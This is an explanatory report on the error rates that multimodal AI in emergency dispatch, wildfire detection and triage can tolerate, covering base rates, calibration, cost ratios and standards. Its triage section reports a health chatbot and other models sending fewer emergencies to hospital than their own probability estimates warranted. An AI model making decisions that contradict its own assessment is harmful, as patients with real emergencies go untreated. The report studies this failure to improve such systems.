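# How reliable multimodal AI must be before it informs time-critical emergency decisions

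## What AI systems do in emergencies and what reliability means

Emergency services use artificial intelligence (AI) to spot smoke in camera images, transcribe emergency calls, rank patients waiting for an ambulance and map the edge of a moving fire. Some of these systems run on multimodal models, which take more than one kind of input, such as images, thermal readings, speech and text. The output usually goes to a person who has seconds or minutes to act on it and may have no other information at that moment. A mistake can send a fire engine to a dust cloud or leave a fire burning that nobody else has reported.

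The use of AI in emergency call centres has grown faster than research on it. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42 percent of 911 emergency call centres in the United States are using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure comes from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals and includes both centres that rely on a tool every day and centres that have only begun to look at one. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched six databases for original studies published since January 2021 and found 18, of which only two were randomised trials. Four of the 18 combined different kinds of input, but all four paired form data with text that dispatchers had typed, and none combined video with speech.

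### From first sign to evacuation

ALERTCalifornia is a network of mountaintop cameras used to detect wildfires, run by the University of California San Diego with the state fire agency, CAL FIRE, and other partners. Each camera turns a full circle every two minutes, taking 12 photographs, and uses near-infrared imaging at night. Software searches the photographs for smoke and sends alerts to a dispatch centre. Before anyone sends an engine, staff check the alert against other cameras, heat-detecting satellites and reports from crews on the ground, according to the California television station KESQ. GovTech's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911* describes a 2:33 a.m. alert in July 2025 that led crews to a fire near Auburn that nobody had phoned in. They put it out while it covered no more than 30 feet by 30 feet. By 2026 the network had more than 1,300 cameras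 and had alerted CAL FIRE to 3,600 fires, more than half of them before any 911 call, according to the agency's *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion*.

Once residents notice the fire, they start to call. A model at this stage takes in speech, text messages and background sound, and can produce a transcript, a translation, an alert when a caller uses certain words, or a spoken reply. *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives examples. Call-takers in Nashville have had live transcription since June 2024. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software alerts supervisors when it detects keywords that point to a critical incident, so that they can follow the call live. Other centres use an AI assistant to answer non-emergency lines, which frees staff for urgent calls. The assistant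 in Jefferson County, Colorado, processes up to 40 percent of calls to the administrative lines. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that Westcomm Regional Dispatch is phasing in a multilingual service of this kind.

Commanders then need to know where the fire is and what crews will find there. Google uses AI to map the boundaries of active wildfires from satellite images in 34 countries (Matias and Brandt, *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, 2026). Injured residents need a medical assessment, and the fullest example of multimodal input for this is still a research prototype. *A Smart-Glasses for Emergency Medical Services via Multimodal Multitask Learning* (Jin, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2025) describes glasses that combine an ambulance worker's spoken account of the symptoms, the patient's vital signs and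 pictures of the scene. The display recommends one of more than 100 treatment protocols, along with a medicine and a dose. Six professional emergency medical technicians tried the glasses in a user study.

When several people need an ambulance and only one is free, a dispatcher has to choose who gets it. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested a tool to help with this choice in two Swedish regions. Its model uses the answers that nurses record during a structured interview, free-text notes, and details such as the patient's age and location. The tool marks the waiting patient with the highest risk score, in red when the model's confidence is high and in orange when it is low. The dispatcher confers with the nurses before sending the ambulance.

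In an evacuation, AI also helps with maps and public warnings. CAL FIRE uses AI mapping to track buildings, the cleared ground around them and evacuation routes across 31 million acres, according to *CAL FIRE turns to AI mapping to sharpen wildfire planning* (FireRescue1, 2026). Google shows its fire boundaries to drivers in its navigation service. Officials have also begun to use chatbots for warnings, sometimes against their agency's rules. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes how a county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic of the winds that Hurricane Isaias might bring to the coast in October 2026, then published the graphic, which was wrong.

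### Information, recommendation, action

These systems differ in how directly their output leads to action. Cameras, transcripts and fire maps supply information. The Swedish tool recommends which patient to send the ambulance to, and the smart glasses recommend which protocol to follow. Both roles are decision support, meaning that the AI output informs a person who makes the decision. In the third role, a system triggers an action by itself, as Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones do. The phones detect the first, weaker seismic waves, and algorithms estimate the epicentre and magnitude within seconds. The alert goes out before the destructive waves arrive, with no human check because that would use up the warning time.

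A model's role depends on how a service uses it, so the same model can move from one role to another. If a dispatch centre sent an engine automatically after every smoke alert, the software would be unchanged, but each false alarm would tie up an engine instead of taking a minute of a dispatcher's time. Human review protects much better against false alarms than against misses, because a reviewer can reject a false alert but has nothing to check when no alert comes. If no camera detects a fire, someone still has to call 911.

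An AI system can cause harm even when it only provides information and doesn't recommend an action. For example, a wrong street name in a transcript can send a fire engine to the wrong place.

### Measures of error

The miss rate is the share of real events that a system fails to report, and sensitivity is one minus the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of non-events that the system reports as events, and specificity is one minus that rate. The positive predictive value is the share of the system's alerts that are correct, which is the chance that an alert on a dispatcher's screen is real. It can't be calculated from the other rates alone because it also depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the event is among the cases the system examines.

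Take a smoke detector with 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, and give it 10,000 scenes of which 1 percent contain a fire.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fire | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 alerts, 95 are correct, or about 16 percent. The detector errs on only one scene in 20, but scenes without fire outnumber scenes with fire by 99 to 1, so even a small share of them swamps the real alerts. In general:

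positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With the same detector, 68 percent of alerts would be correct at a base rate of 10 percent, and fewer than 2 percent would be correct at a base rate of 0.1 percent. To make half the alerts correct at the original base rate of 1 percent, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to just under 1 percent.

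Real base rates can be far lower than this. At 12 photographs every two minutes, the 1,211 cameras that ALERTCalifornia had in 2025 produced about 10 million photographs a day. CAL FIRE's jurisdiction had 7,553 wildfires in 2024, or about 21 a day. If the software raised a false alarm on one photograph in 10,000, dispatchers would face about 1,000 false alarms a day. This calculation is rough, since a single fire or dust storm appears in many photographs, but it gives a reason to ask whether a quoted false alarm rate is per photograph or per camera per day.

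Miss rates also depend on the choice of denominator. GovTech reports that the cameras detected 1,668 of the 7,553 fires in 2024, or 22 percent. The other 78 percent cannot all be counted as misses by the smoke software, because a camera cannot see a fire hidden behind a mountain. A buyer of the software needs the miss rate among fires in view of a camera, while a fire chief planning cover for a district needs the rate among all fires. Neither GovTech nor CAL FIRE reports how many alerts were false alarms caused by dust or cloud, so readers cannot calculate a positive predictive value from their figures.

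Many models also output a probability. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30 in 100 calls given a 30 percent risk prove critical. A model can rank calls well and still be poorly calibrated. *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* reports a test on calls from 2025, of which 24.2 percent had a critical outcome. Among the 1,019 calls with the highest risk scores, 791 did, so the ranking would have helped a dispatcher considerably. But the reported calibration figures imply that a stated risk of 50 percent corresponded to a real frequency of about 22 percent. The model's average squared gap between probability and outcome was 0.188, slightly worse than the 0.183 obtained by giving every call the average risk. The likely causes are that critical outcomes occurred at a different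 rate in the data used to build the model, and that its developers deliberately gave some outcomes extra weight in training.

Such an error matters once a service sets a decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better on average than not acting. A threshold of 50 percent would in practice be a threshold of 22 percent. Services will often have no calibration figures to consult. None of the 11 model-development studies in the review by Lee and colleagues assessed calibration.

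### Reliability beyond average accuracy

The detector in the worked example is right for 9,500 of 10,000 scenes, an accuracy of 95 percent. A detector that never raised an alert would be right for 9,900 and would find no fires. Accuracy doesn't show this because it combines missed fires with false alarms. It also pools clear days with smoky nights. *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026) reviews 198 studies of automated emergency response using criteria from reliability engineering. The criteria include accuracy, but also timeliness, uptime, fault tolerance, operation over degraded communications and the performance of the people involved.

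Reliability also includes consistency. A model should give the same answer when a user rewords a question, and current models do not always do so. In *AI4Fire*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) reworded a question about fire danger in two ways and found that the ranking of the models changed. These were single runs, so part of the change may be chance, but chance variation also matters in an emergency because a dispatcher gets only a single run.

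A model that performed well in the laboratory can do worse because of the equipment and surroundings in which it is used. In the smart-glasses project, one speech recogniser got about 14 percent of words wrong with a desktop microphone. It got about 32 percent wrong on speech recorded at the same time through the glasses' microphone, which cuts off high frequencies. The protocol recommendation is based on the recogniser's text, so a reliability figure for the recommendation means little unless the test used the glasses' microphone.

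Jin and colleagues also had to make the model faster, because a correct dose is of no use to the patient if it appears after the technician has given the injection. Symptoms, vital signs and pictures reach the glasses at different moments, and standard software would reprocess the earlier data each time something new came in. The team stored the intermediate results and moved some of the computation to a nearby server, which made the model 1.9 to 11.7 times faster.

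If outages are random, the share of fires a detector finds is its sensitivity multiplied by the share of time it is running. A detector with 95 percent sensitivity that runs 98 percent of the time will then find about 93 percent of fires. But outages may well not be random, because a large fire can bring down the power line or radio link that the detector needs. In that case, the detector is most likely to be off during the largest fires.

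### Correct answers and good decisions

Developers commonly test models against encoded ground truth, meaning correct answers recorded in the test data beforehand, so that a program can score the models' answers. Zhao and colleagues built their wildfire benchmark entirely this way. Its 1,446 test items include photographs with or without smoke and questions about a database of past fires, and each has an exact or numerical answer that needs no human judge. This scoring is inexpensive and repeatable, and it lets anyone compare dozens of models on the same cases.

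A correct answer in this sense can still be a poor guide to action. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the model predicts how many personnel will be assigned to a fire the next day, and the answer key is the number that fire managers filed. If the managers assigned too few people, a model that predicts their number is marked correct, even though following its answer would leave the fire understaffed.

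In the Swedish trial, Spangler and colleagues counted a dispatch as correct when the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest early-warning score, calculated from vital signs the ambulance crew measured on arrival. The dispatcher didn't have these measurements when choosing, so whether a choice counted as correct depended partly on luck. The luck should roughly even out across 1,245 situations, so it is fair to compare the 68.3 percent of correct dispatches with the tool to the 62.5 percent without it. It would be unfair to judge an individual dispatcher by the same standard.

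Live decision quality is how good responders' decisions are when they use a system, judged by their timing, the information available and the consequences. It can stay the same while a model's score rises. In 2024, California's cameras detected 1,668 fires, 636 of them before anyone called 911. The other 1,032 detections were also correct, but how much they helped depends on whether the alerts changed what dispatchers sent or how soon they sent it.

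## Working out the error rate a decision can tolerate

The tolerable error rate for an emergency system depends on the consequences of each kind of error, how common the event is and what responders would do without the system. A dispatcher who glances at a camera image after each alert can tolerate many false alarms, but an alert that sends armed police to a school has to be right far more often.

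### From costs to a decision threshold

Suppose a dispatcher has to decide whether to send an engine to possible smoke. If there is no fire, the trip is wasted, and that cost counts as 1. If there is a fire and no engine goes, the cost is r. This is the cost ratio, the number of times worse a miss is than a false alarm. When the probability of a fire is p, sending the engine has an expected cost of 1 − p and holding it back has an expected cost of p × r. The two are equal when

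p = 1 ÷ (1 + r)

When the probability of a fire is above this decision threshold, sending the engine does less harm, on average, than not sending it. If a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 16.7 percent. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 4.8 percent, and the dispatcher should send engines to many places where there is probably no fire.

The calculation also works in reverse, because the probability at which someone would act shows how they weigh the two kinds of error. *Extensions to Decision Curve Analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A fire chief may find it hard to say how many wasted trips equal one missed fire, but can probably say how likely a fire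 must be to justify sending an engine.

Some systems give only a yes or a no. Acting on their alerts is worthwhile if the positive predictive value is above the decision threshold, which sets a limit on false alarms:

highest tolerable false alarm rate = sensitivity × r × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

For a system with 95 percent sensitivity and a base rate of 1 percent, the limits are as follows.

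| Cost ratio r | Decision threshold | Highest tolerable false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.96% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 19.2% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 96% |

The smoke detector in the earlier worked example had a false alarm rate of 5 percent. At a cost ratio of 5, where a miss counts as much as 5 false alarms, using it is slightly worse than ignoring it. Over 10,000 scenes, its 5 misses and 495 false alarms are equivalent to 520 false alarms, while ignoring the detector and missing all 100 fires is equivalent to 500. At a cost ratio of 20, the totals are 595 with the detector and 2,000 without it.

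These limits are lenient in one respect, because they treat every false alarm as equally harmful. A dispatcher who has dismissed 50 alerts in a shift may stop checking them properly, so later false alarms can do more harm than the first.

### Why the probabilities need to be calibrated

The threshold rule works only if the model is well calibrated. A service with a cost ratio of 20 should act on any call with a risk above 4.8 percent. If the model gives a group of calls a risk of 2 percent, but 10 percent of them turn out to be critical, the rule leaves all of those callers waiting when the service should have acted.

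*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) quantifies this kind of error using Portuguese commands from a standard language dataset. A model could act on a command or pass it to a person for review, and a wrong action counted as much as ten reviews. With that weighting, the model should act only when its confidence is at least 90 percent. A well-calibrated model that followed this rule had an average loss equivalent to 0.248 reviews per command. A poorly calibrated one had a loss of 0.99, hardly better than having a person review everything. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor, reduced that loss only to 0.79.

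A service can also choose its threshold from past cases by finding the one that would have given the lowest total loss, even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. This works if the model ranks cases well and nothing important changes, but it requires enough past errors to learn from. When a wrong action was weighted as heavily as 100 reviews, the threshold chosen this way depended on a handful of errors. For one model, it gave a loss of 0.90 per command on new data, compared with 0.59 for the threshold from the formula. Emergency services have the same difficulty because their worst errors are rare.

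Calibration matters most near the threshold. A service that acts at 4.8 percent needs to know whether calls with a stated risk of about 5 percent turn critical about 5 percent of the time. A model can be well calibrated on average across all calls and still be wrong about these.

### NIST's test for recognising public safety events

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has built an assumption about how serious errors are into a test of multimodal models. In NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition*, published on 28 May 2026, a model receives three still images from a video and a fixed text prompt. It must answer yes or no to whether the images show evidence of a public safety event. The videos are scripted and mostly filmed from a distance, and people watched them to supply the correct answers. The test uses 9,000 images in 3,000 trials.

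The score starts from an expected cost:

cost = miss cost × base rate × miss rate + false alarm cost × (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate

NIST sets the cost of a miss at 1, the cost of a false alarm at 20 and the base rate at 1 percent. It then divides the result by the cost of the better of two trivial policies, always alerting or never alerting. With these values never alerting is cheaper, at 0.01, and the formula becomes

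score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

A perfect system scores 0 and a system that never alerts scores 1. A system that misses 5 percent of events and raises false alarms on 0.1 percent of non-events scores 0.05 + 1.98 = 2.03, so by this measure a dispatch centre would do better without it. To score below 1 with the same miss rate, the system would need a false alarm rate below 0.048 percent, or about one in 2,100 non-events.

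If the two costs were swapped, the factor of 1,980 would fall to 4.95 and the same system would score about 0.055. The swap would also lower the threshold for alerting the dispatcher from a 95.2 percent probability of an event, under NIST's costs, to 4.8 percent.

NIST doesn't explain why it chose these weights, and its own description of the two errors makes them hard to defend. In the specification, a false alarm means a dispatcher reviews images for nothing, and a miss means a dispatcher gets no alert about a real event. The weights make a needless review of three images count 20 times as much as not hearing about a shooting, and few dispatchers would agree with that. NIST's earlier tests gave misses more weight than false alarms. In *The TRECVid 2008 Event Detection Evaluation*, Rose, Fiscus and colleagues describe a NIST test on airport surveillance video that set a miss at 10 and a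 false alarm at 1, after discussions with researchers and users. In a 2011 test of finding events such as parades in video, NIST set a miss at 80 and a false alarm at 1.

A heavy penalty for false alarms would make more sense if an alert triggered an armed response. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, reports a false alarm at a Baltimore high school, where four teenagers were waiting for a ride home after football practice. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, describes one system that identified six real firearms and a similar one that mistook a bag of chips for a weapon and brought in police. But a miss would leave a gun in a school, so even here, penalizing false alarms 20 times as heavily as misses would need justification.

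By August 2026 NIST had published one result for the test. *AITE Test Results* gives an unnamed example model a score of 0.0688 (95 percent confidence interval 0.0309 to 0.104). Under the published formula, a single false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66 to the score. So either the model raised no false alarms and missed 6.9 percent of events, or NIST calculated the score with different weights. The two separate error rates would show which is right, but the page doesn't list them.

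A test with no false alarms would still leave a good deal of doubt. A system that raises false alarms on 0.1 percent of non-events in the long run has about a 5 percent chance of raising none in 3,000, and its long-run score would be near 2. NIST calculates its confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the test results. If those contain no false alarms, none of the resamples will either, and the interval would be much too narrow.

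NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) and *AITE Overview* describe plans for a public leaderboard, harder tasks and possibly more kinds of input. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that readers shouldn't expect similar performance on new data and tasks. If NIST or the developer supplies the miss rate and the false alarm rate, a buyer can still use the test by combining those rates with local costs and a local base rate.

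### Unstated costs in medical triage

A system that makes recommendations trades misses against false alarms even if nobody has specified how it should. The clearest evidence comes from medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, but it involves only text, so it doesn't directly show how models that process images or callers' speech behave.

*ChatGPT Health Performance in a Structured Test of Triage Recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 short patient descriptions, and the researchers submitted each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and a remark that might sway the assessment. For each of the 960 versions, the service had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going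 to the emergency department immediately. It recommended the emergency department for only 31 of the 64 clear emergencies (48 percent).

The 48 percent figure rests on only two medical scenarios. One was an asthma attack that an inhaler had only partly relieved. The service missed it in 28 of 32 responses, often remarking that the patient could still speak in full sentences. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which it missed in 5 of 32. The service was also tested on 128 versions of textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta) and caught every one. Overall, it caught 159 of 192 emergencies, or 83 percent. The 48 percent is better read as a warning about patients who are getting worse but don't yet look desperate than as the share of all emergencies the service would catch. The prompt also told the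 service to choose an answer even when it would normally ask a question first, whereas a human call-taker could have asked.

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) went back to the same vignettes in July to find out whether the service had failed to recognise the danger or had recognised it but set its threshold too high. In one query they asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and in a separate query they asked whether the patient should go. Together, the two answers imply a cost ratio. For example, a model that sends patients whenever it puts the probability above 10 percent behaves as though a missed emergency were nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning, then repeated the decision query with stated cost ratios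 ranging from 100 to 1 in favour of avoiding unnecessary visits to 100 to 1 in favour of catching emergencies.

The main analysis used 576 cases, of which 64 were emergencies. It left out 384 cases in which physicians thought the patient needed urgent attention but weren't sure the patient had to go to an emergency department. ChatGPT Health caught 48 percent of the emergencies and sent about 10 percent of the other patients to an emergency department unnecessarily. When they weren't told how serious each kind of error was, the other model families in the main comparison caught 94 to 100 percent of the emergencies and sent 12 to 28 percent of the other patients unnecessarily.

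All the models were good at ranking patients by risk. The standard measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Random guessing would score 0.5. In the main comparison, the models scored between 0.95 and 0.99, including GPT-5-mini, the model reported to be behind ChatGPT Health. On a larger set of 1,248 cases, with uncertain cases counted as emergencies, they scored between 0.88 and 0.94.

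So GPT-5-mini already had most of the relevant knowledge, and stating how much worse one error was than the other helped it use more of that knowledge. When the prompt described a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies the model caught rose by roughly 50 percent, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. On the larger set, the share rose by roughly 30 percent, with slightly more unnecessary referrals.

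The lack of extra referrals somewhat weakens the explanation that the threshold was simply too high. Lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms. If it caused no more false alarms here, the original decisions were also inconsistent with the model's own probabilities. Yamin and colleagues partly accept this. At ChatGPT Health's actual false alarm rate, the probabilities from GPT-5-mini should have allowed it to catch more emergencies than it did, so a badly chosen threshold can't account for the whole gap.

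Whether the service did worse than its rivals depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. In the main analysis it made 33 misses and about 51 false alarms. A model at the bad end of both default ranges, catching 94 percent and sending 28 percent unnecessarily, would make about 4 misses and 143 false alarms. That model is the better choice if a miss is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would surely put the ratio well above that for a life-threatening condition. Staff at an overcrowded emergency department might disagree about milder cases, and the researchers say that no single ratio is right for everyone.

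The researchers also couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, because the version in the original evaluation was no longer available and OpenAI hadn't published its instructions or safeguards. The main ranking scores depend on the same two emergency scenarios as the 48 percent figure. Most of the models were poorly calibrated, so the researchers suggest that a hospital choose the threshold using a sample of its own reviewed cases.

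Models also differed in how well they followed a stated ratio. GPT and DeepSeek models followed it closely when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to it. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at extreme ratios.

Small models, which a dispatch centre might run on its own computers to keep calls private, are harder to steer. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on cases from fields such as finance, medicine and equipment failure. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Their probabilities also shifted when the prompt mentioned costs, even though the evidence was the same. The researchers then removed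 one or both costs from some prompts. Before training, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11 to 43 percent of cases. Training raised this to at least 93 percent for five of the six.

This is a good reason to keep the costs out of the model. A service can have the model output only a probability and use ordinary software to compare it with the threshold. The service can then inspect and change the cost ratio, and the model can't misapply it.

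### The cost of delay

In an emergency, even a correct alert loses value with each minute of delay. In *Predicting Survival from Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Larsen, Eisenberg and colleagues (1993) modelled how treatment delays affected survival among 1,667 patients in King County, Washington, whose hearts had stopped in a rhythm that an electric shock can correct. They estimated that 67 percent would survive if all treatment began at collapse. Each minute of delay lowered that estimate by 2.3 percentage points for chest compressions, 1.1 for the shock and 2.1 for advanced care, or 5.5 points if all three were late. These patients were more likely to survive than most people with cardiac arrest, and treatment has changed since, so the figures illustrate the scale of the effect but wouldn't hold for every arrest today.

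A service can use a figure like this to estimate how many deaths would result from delaying treatment for human review. Suppose software that listens to emergency calls flags 100 possible cardiac arrests, of which 20 are real, and checking each one delays all treatment by a minute. The checks prevent 80 unnecessary ambulance trips. But if each minute of delay lowers the probability of survival by 0.055, they also lead to 20 × 0.055, or about 1.1, additional deaths. The service is in effect accepting one death to avoid about 73 unnecessary trips. That might be right if those trips would leave other patients without an ambulance, but the service should make that choice deliberately. In practice, a centre could avoid most of the additional deaths by sending the ambulance at once and checking while it is on the way.

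Being able to check first also changes the threshold rule. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) showed that a doctor who can order a test needs two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, test between the two, and treat immediately above the upper one.

A dispatcher who can check a second camera is in the same position. Suppose a wasted trip counts as a loss of 1, a missed fire as 20 and a check of the second camera as 0.1, and that the second camera is always right. If checking takes no time, the dispatcher should check whenever the probability of a fire is between 0.5 and 90 percent. If checking delays the engine enough to add a loss of 5 when the fire is real, that range shrinks to between 0.7 and 15 percent. Above 15 percent, the dispatcher should send the engine at once.

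The harm from a miss also depends partly on delay. When a smoke camera fails to report a fire, somebody usually still reports it by calling 911, so the harm from the miss is the damage the fire does in the meantime. The delay may be a few minutes near a town but hours in a remote canyon at night, where the same miss rate is much harder to tolerate. The cost ratio therefore depends partly on the place and on how else people would learn of a fire there.

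NIST's test does not measure how early a model can recognize an event. The specification begins with the risk that a slow response will cause loss of life, but when an event occurs, the model answers after seeing three images, from the event's start, middle and end. A model gets no credit for being able to answer correctly from the first image alone.

### An absolute bar or a comparison with present practice

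Analysts can use expected cost to compare a system with doing nothing, but emergency services already make these decisions without it. One view is that a system should pass if it does better than present practice. The other is that it should meet a fixed standard, however badly people perform without it.

The argument for comparing a system with current practice, rather than with a fixed standard, is that rejecting an imperfect system also harms people. Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled this for self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good*. They found that allowing the cars on the road once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver would save more lives over the long run than waiting until they were nearly perfect. California's smoke cameras detect fewer than a quarter of fires, which would fail any plausible fixed standard for sensitivity, but they report hundreds of fires a year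 before anyone calls 911. The Swedish dispatch tool would also struggle to meet a fixed standard, since dispatchers using it still made the wrong choice in nearly a third of cases, but they did better than dispatchers without it.

Supporters of a fixed standard can reasonably object to judging a tool against present practice, which may be poor. A service that misses a third of its critical calls shouldn't use that record to justify a tool that misses 30 percent when a better one is available. Often nobody has measured present practice. The ChatGPT Health evaluation compared the tool's answers with those agreed by physicians, but didn't examine what the same patients would have done without it, so it can't show whether ChatGPT Health left them better or worse off.

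Software that improves results on average can still make them worse for some callers, such as those whose accent it transcribes badly. A fault in shared software can also affect every dispatch centre that uses it at the same time, whereas tired call-takers in different cities make mistakes more or less independently.

Comparing a new system with present practice also requires weighing misses against false alarms. Suppose present practice misses 20 percent of events with a false alarm rate of 2 percent, and a new system would miss 10 percent with a false alarm rate of 4 percent. In 10,000 cases with a base rate of 1 percent, the new system prevents 10 misses and adds 198 false alarms. It is better only if a miss is at least about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. This weighing is unnecessary only when one option is at least as good on both kinds of error.

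How to set the tolerable error rate depends mostly on whether the old safeguards stay in place. If a system adds information while the phone lines, crews and call-takers remain as they were, it is enough to compare it with current practice, counting the added workload against it. If the system replaces a safeguard or acts by itself, nothing backs up its misses, so a fixed limit on the worst errors is also worth setting. Some existing standards contain numerical limits of this kind.

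The emergency service that answers for the outcome is best placed to choose the cost ratio. Its medical director or fire chief should propose a value, and the public body that oversees the service should approve it. Residents should also have a say, because misses and false alarms harm different people, such as a resident whose house burns and a student searched at gunpoint. Developers are badly placed to choose because they don't suffer from either error, and the triage results show that a model's default can change with its reasoning setting. A testing body such as NIST has to pick some value to produce a single score, but it can't know how much a wasted trip affects a rural fire station with one engine.

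People who favour different ratios don't need to agree on an exact number. If a system beats present practice at every ratio from 5 to 50, people who favour 10 and people who favour 40 can both approve it. If it beats present practice only on one side of 20, they need to agree only on whether the ratio should be above or below 20.

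## Reliability levels in existing standards and laws

Emergency medicine and industrial safety had numerical limits on error long before dispatch centres began using AI. Rules written specifically for AI mostly require reliability without giving a number. The older figures measure different things, and some seem applicable to an AI model but aren't.

### Under-triage and over-triage

Ambulance crews in the United States follow a national guideline when deciding which injured patients to take to a trauma centre, a hospital with extra staff and equipment for severe injuries. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) describes two measures of how well this works. Under-triage, the miss rate, is the share of seriously injured patients who end up at an ordinary hospital, and the target is at most 5 percent. Over-triage, the false alarm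 rate, is the share of patients with minor or moderate injuries whom crews take to a trauma centre unnecessarily, and the target is at most 35 percent.

Trauma systems tolerate more over-triage than under-triage because under-triage leads to deaths. One major study found that seriously injured adults were 20 percent less likely to die in hospital if they were treated at a top-level trauma centre. An unnecessary trip to one mainly wastes resources. This explains why the limit on over-triage is much looser, but not why the limits are 5 percent for under-triage and 35 percent for over-triage rather than, say, 3 and 50. Newgard and colleagues cite the targets from the American College of Surgeons and don't derive them from costs.

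The two limits still imply a minimum for how much worse it is to miss a seriously injured patient than to make an unnecessary trip to a trauma centre. If 10 percent of patients are seriously injured, a triage rule that only just meets both limits is better than sending nobody to a trauma centre only if a miss is at least 3.3 times as bad. If 2 percent are seriously injured, a miss has to be at least 18 times as bad.

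Under-triage in practice is well above the limit. A systematic review found under-triage rates of 14 to 34 percent and over-triage rates of 12 to 31 percent. Under-triage of children reaches 51 percent in some research, and half of seriously injured older adults in the United States are treated outside trauma centres. An AI tool with 10 percent under-triage would fail the standard but still be a large improvement on current practice.

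Evaluators can apply both measures to an AI model that sorts patients if they later find out how badly each patient was hurt. Researchers often define a serious injury as an Injury Severity Score of at least 16, which combines the worst injuries in three body regions. Others count patients who needed a blood transfusion or certain operations, or who died. A buyer comparing two products needs to check that both developers used the same definition.

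The meaning of an over-triage limit also depends on the denominator. Some hospital audits calculate over-triage as the share of trauma-team call-outs that were unnecessary, which is one minus the positive predictive value. If 10 percent of patients are seriously injured, a rule that just meets the guideline's limits would send patients to a trauma centre of whom about 23 percent were seriously injured. If the 35 percent limit applied to the audits' measure instead, that share would have to be at least 65 percent.

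The 5 percent limit also applies to the whole triage process, not to each part. One of the guideline's criteria, a heart rate higher than the systolic blood pressure, had a sensitivity of only 37 percent and a specificity of 85 percent in pooled studies. It is still useful because crews combine it with many other signs, each of which identifies some patients that the others miss. An AI alert with a similar sensitivity can be useful if it adds to these signs, but not if it replaces them.

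For the 2011 edition, the guideline's panel required a new criterion to have a positive predictive value of at least 20 percent. It dropped that rule in 2021 because the value depends on how common serious injury is in each study. For example, the heart-rate sign would pass with a value of 22 percent in a study where 10 percent of patients are seriously injured, but fail with a value of 5 percent where only 2 percent are. The panel now looks for a positive likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate) of at least 2, or an AUROC of at least 0.60. The heart-rate sign's likelihood ratio is about 2.5 however common serious injury is.

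### The 20 percent threshold for car crashes

Some cars automatically call for help after a crash and send data that software can use to estimate how badly the occupants are hurt. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) convened a panel to decide how to use these estimates. CDC's *Recommendations from the Expert Panel* (2008) set the threshold at a 20 percent risk of severe injury.

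In the panel's protocol, the car transmits its change in speed, the direction of the impact, seat belt use, vehicle type and whether there were several impacts. The company that runs the service calculates the risk. If it is above 20 percent, an adviser calls the occupants, asks about their ages and injuries, and revises the estimate. If the risk is still above 20 percent, the adviser warns the 911 centre. An occupant who doesn't answer still counts as high-risk.

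The panel met three times in 2007 and 2008 and gave no calculation to support its 20 percent threshold, which implies that a missed severe injury is four times as bad as a false alarm. The panel also recommended pilot studies because nobody had used such data in clinical decisions before.

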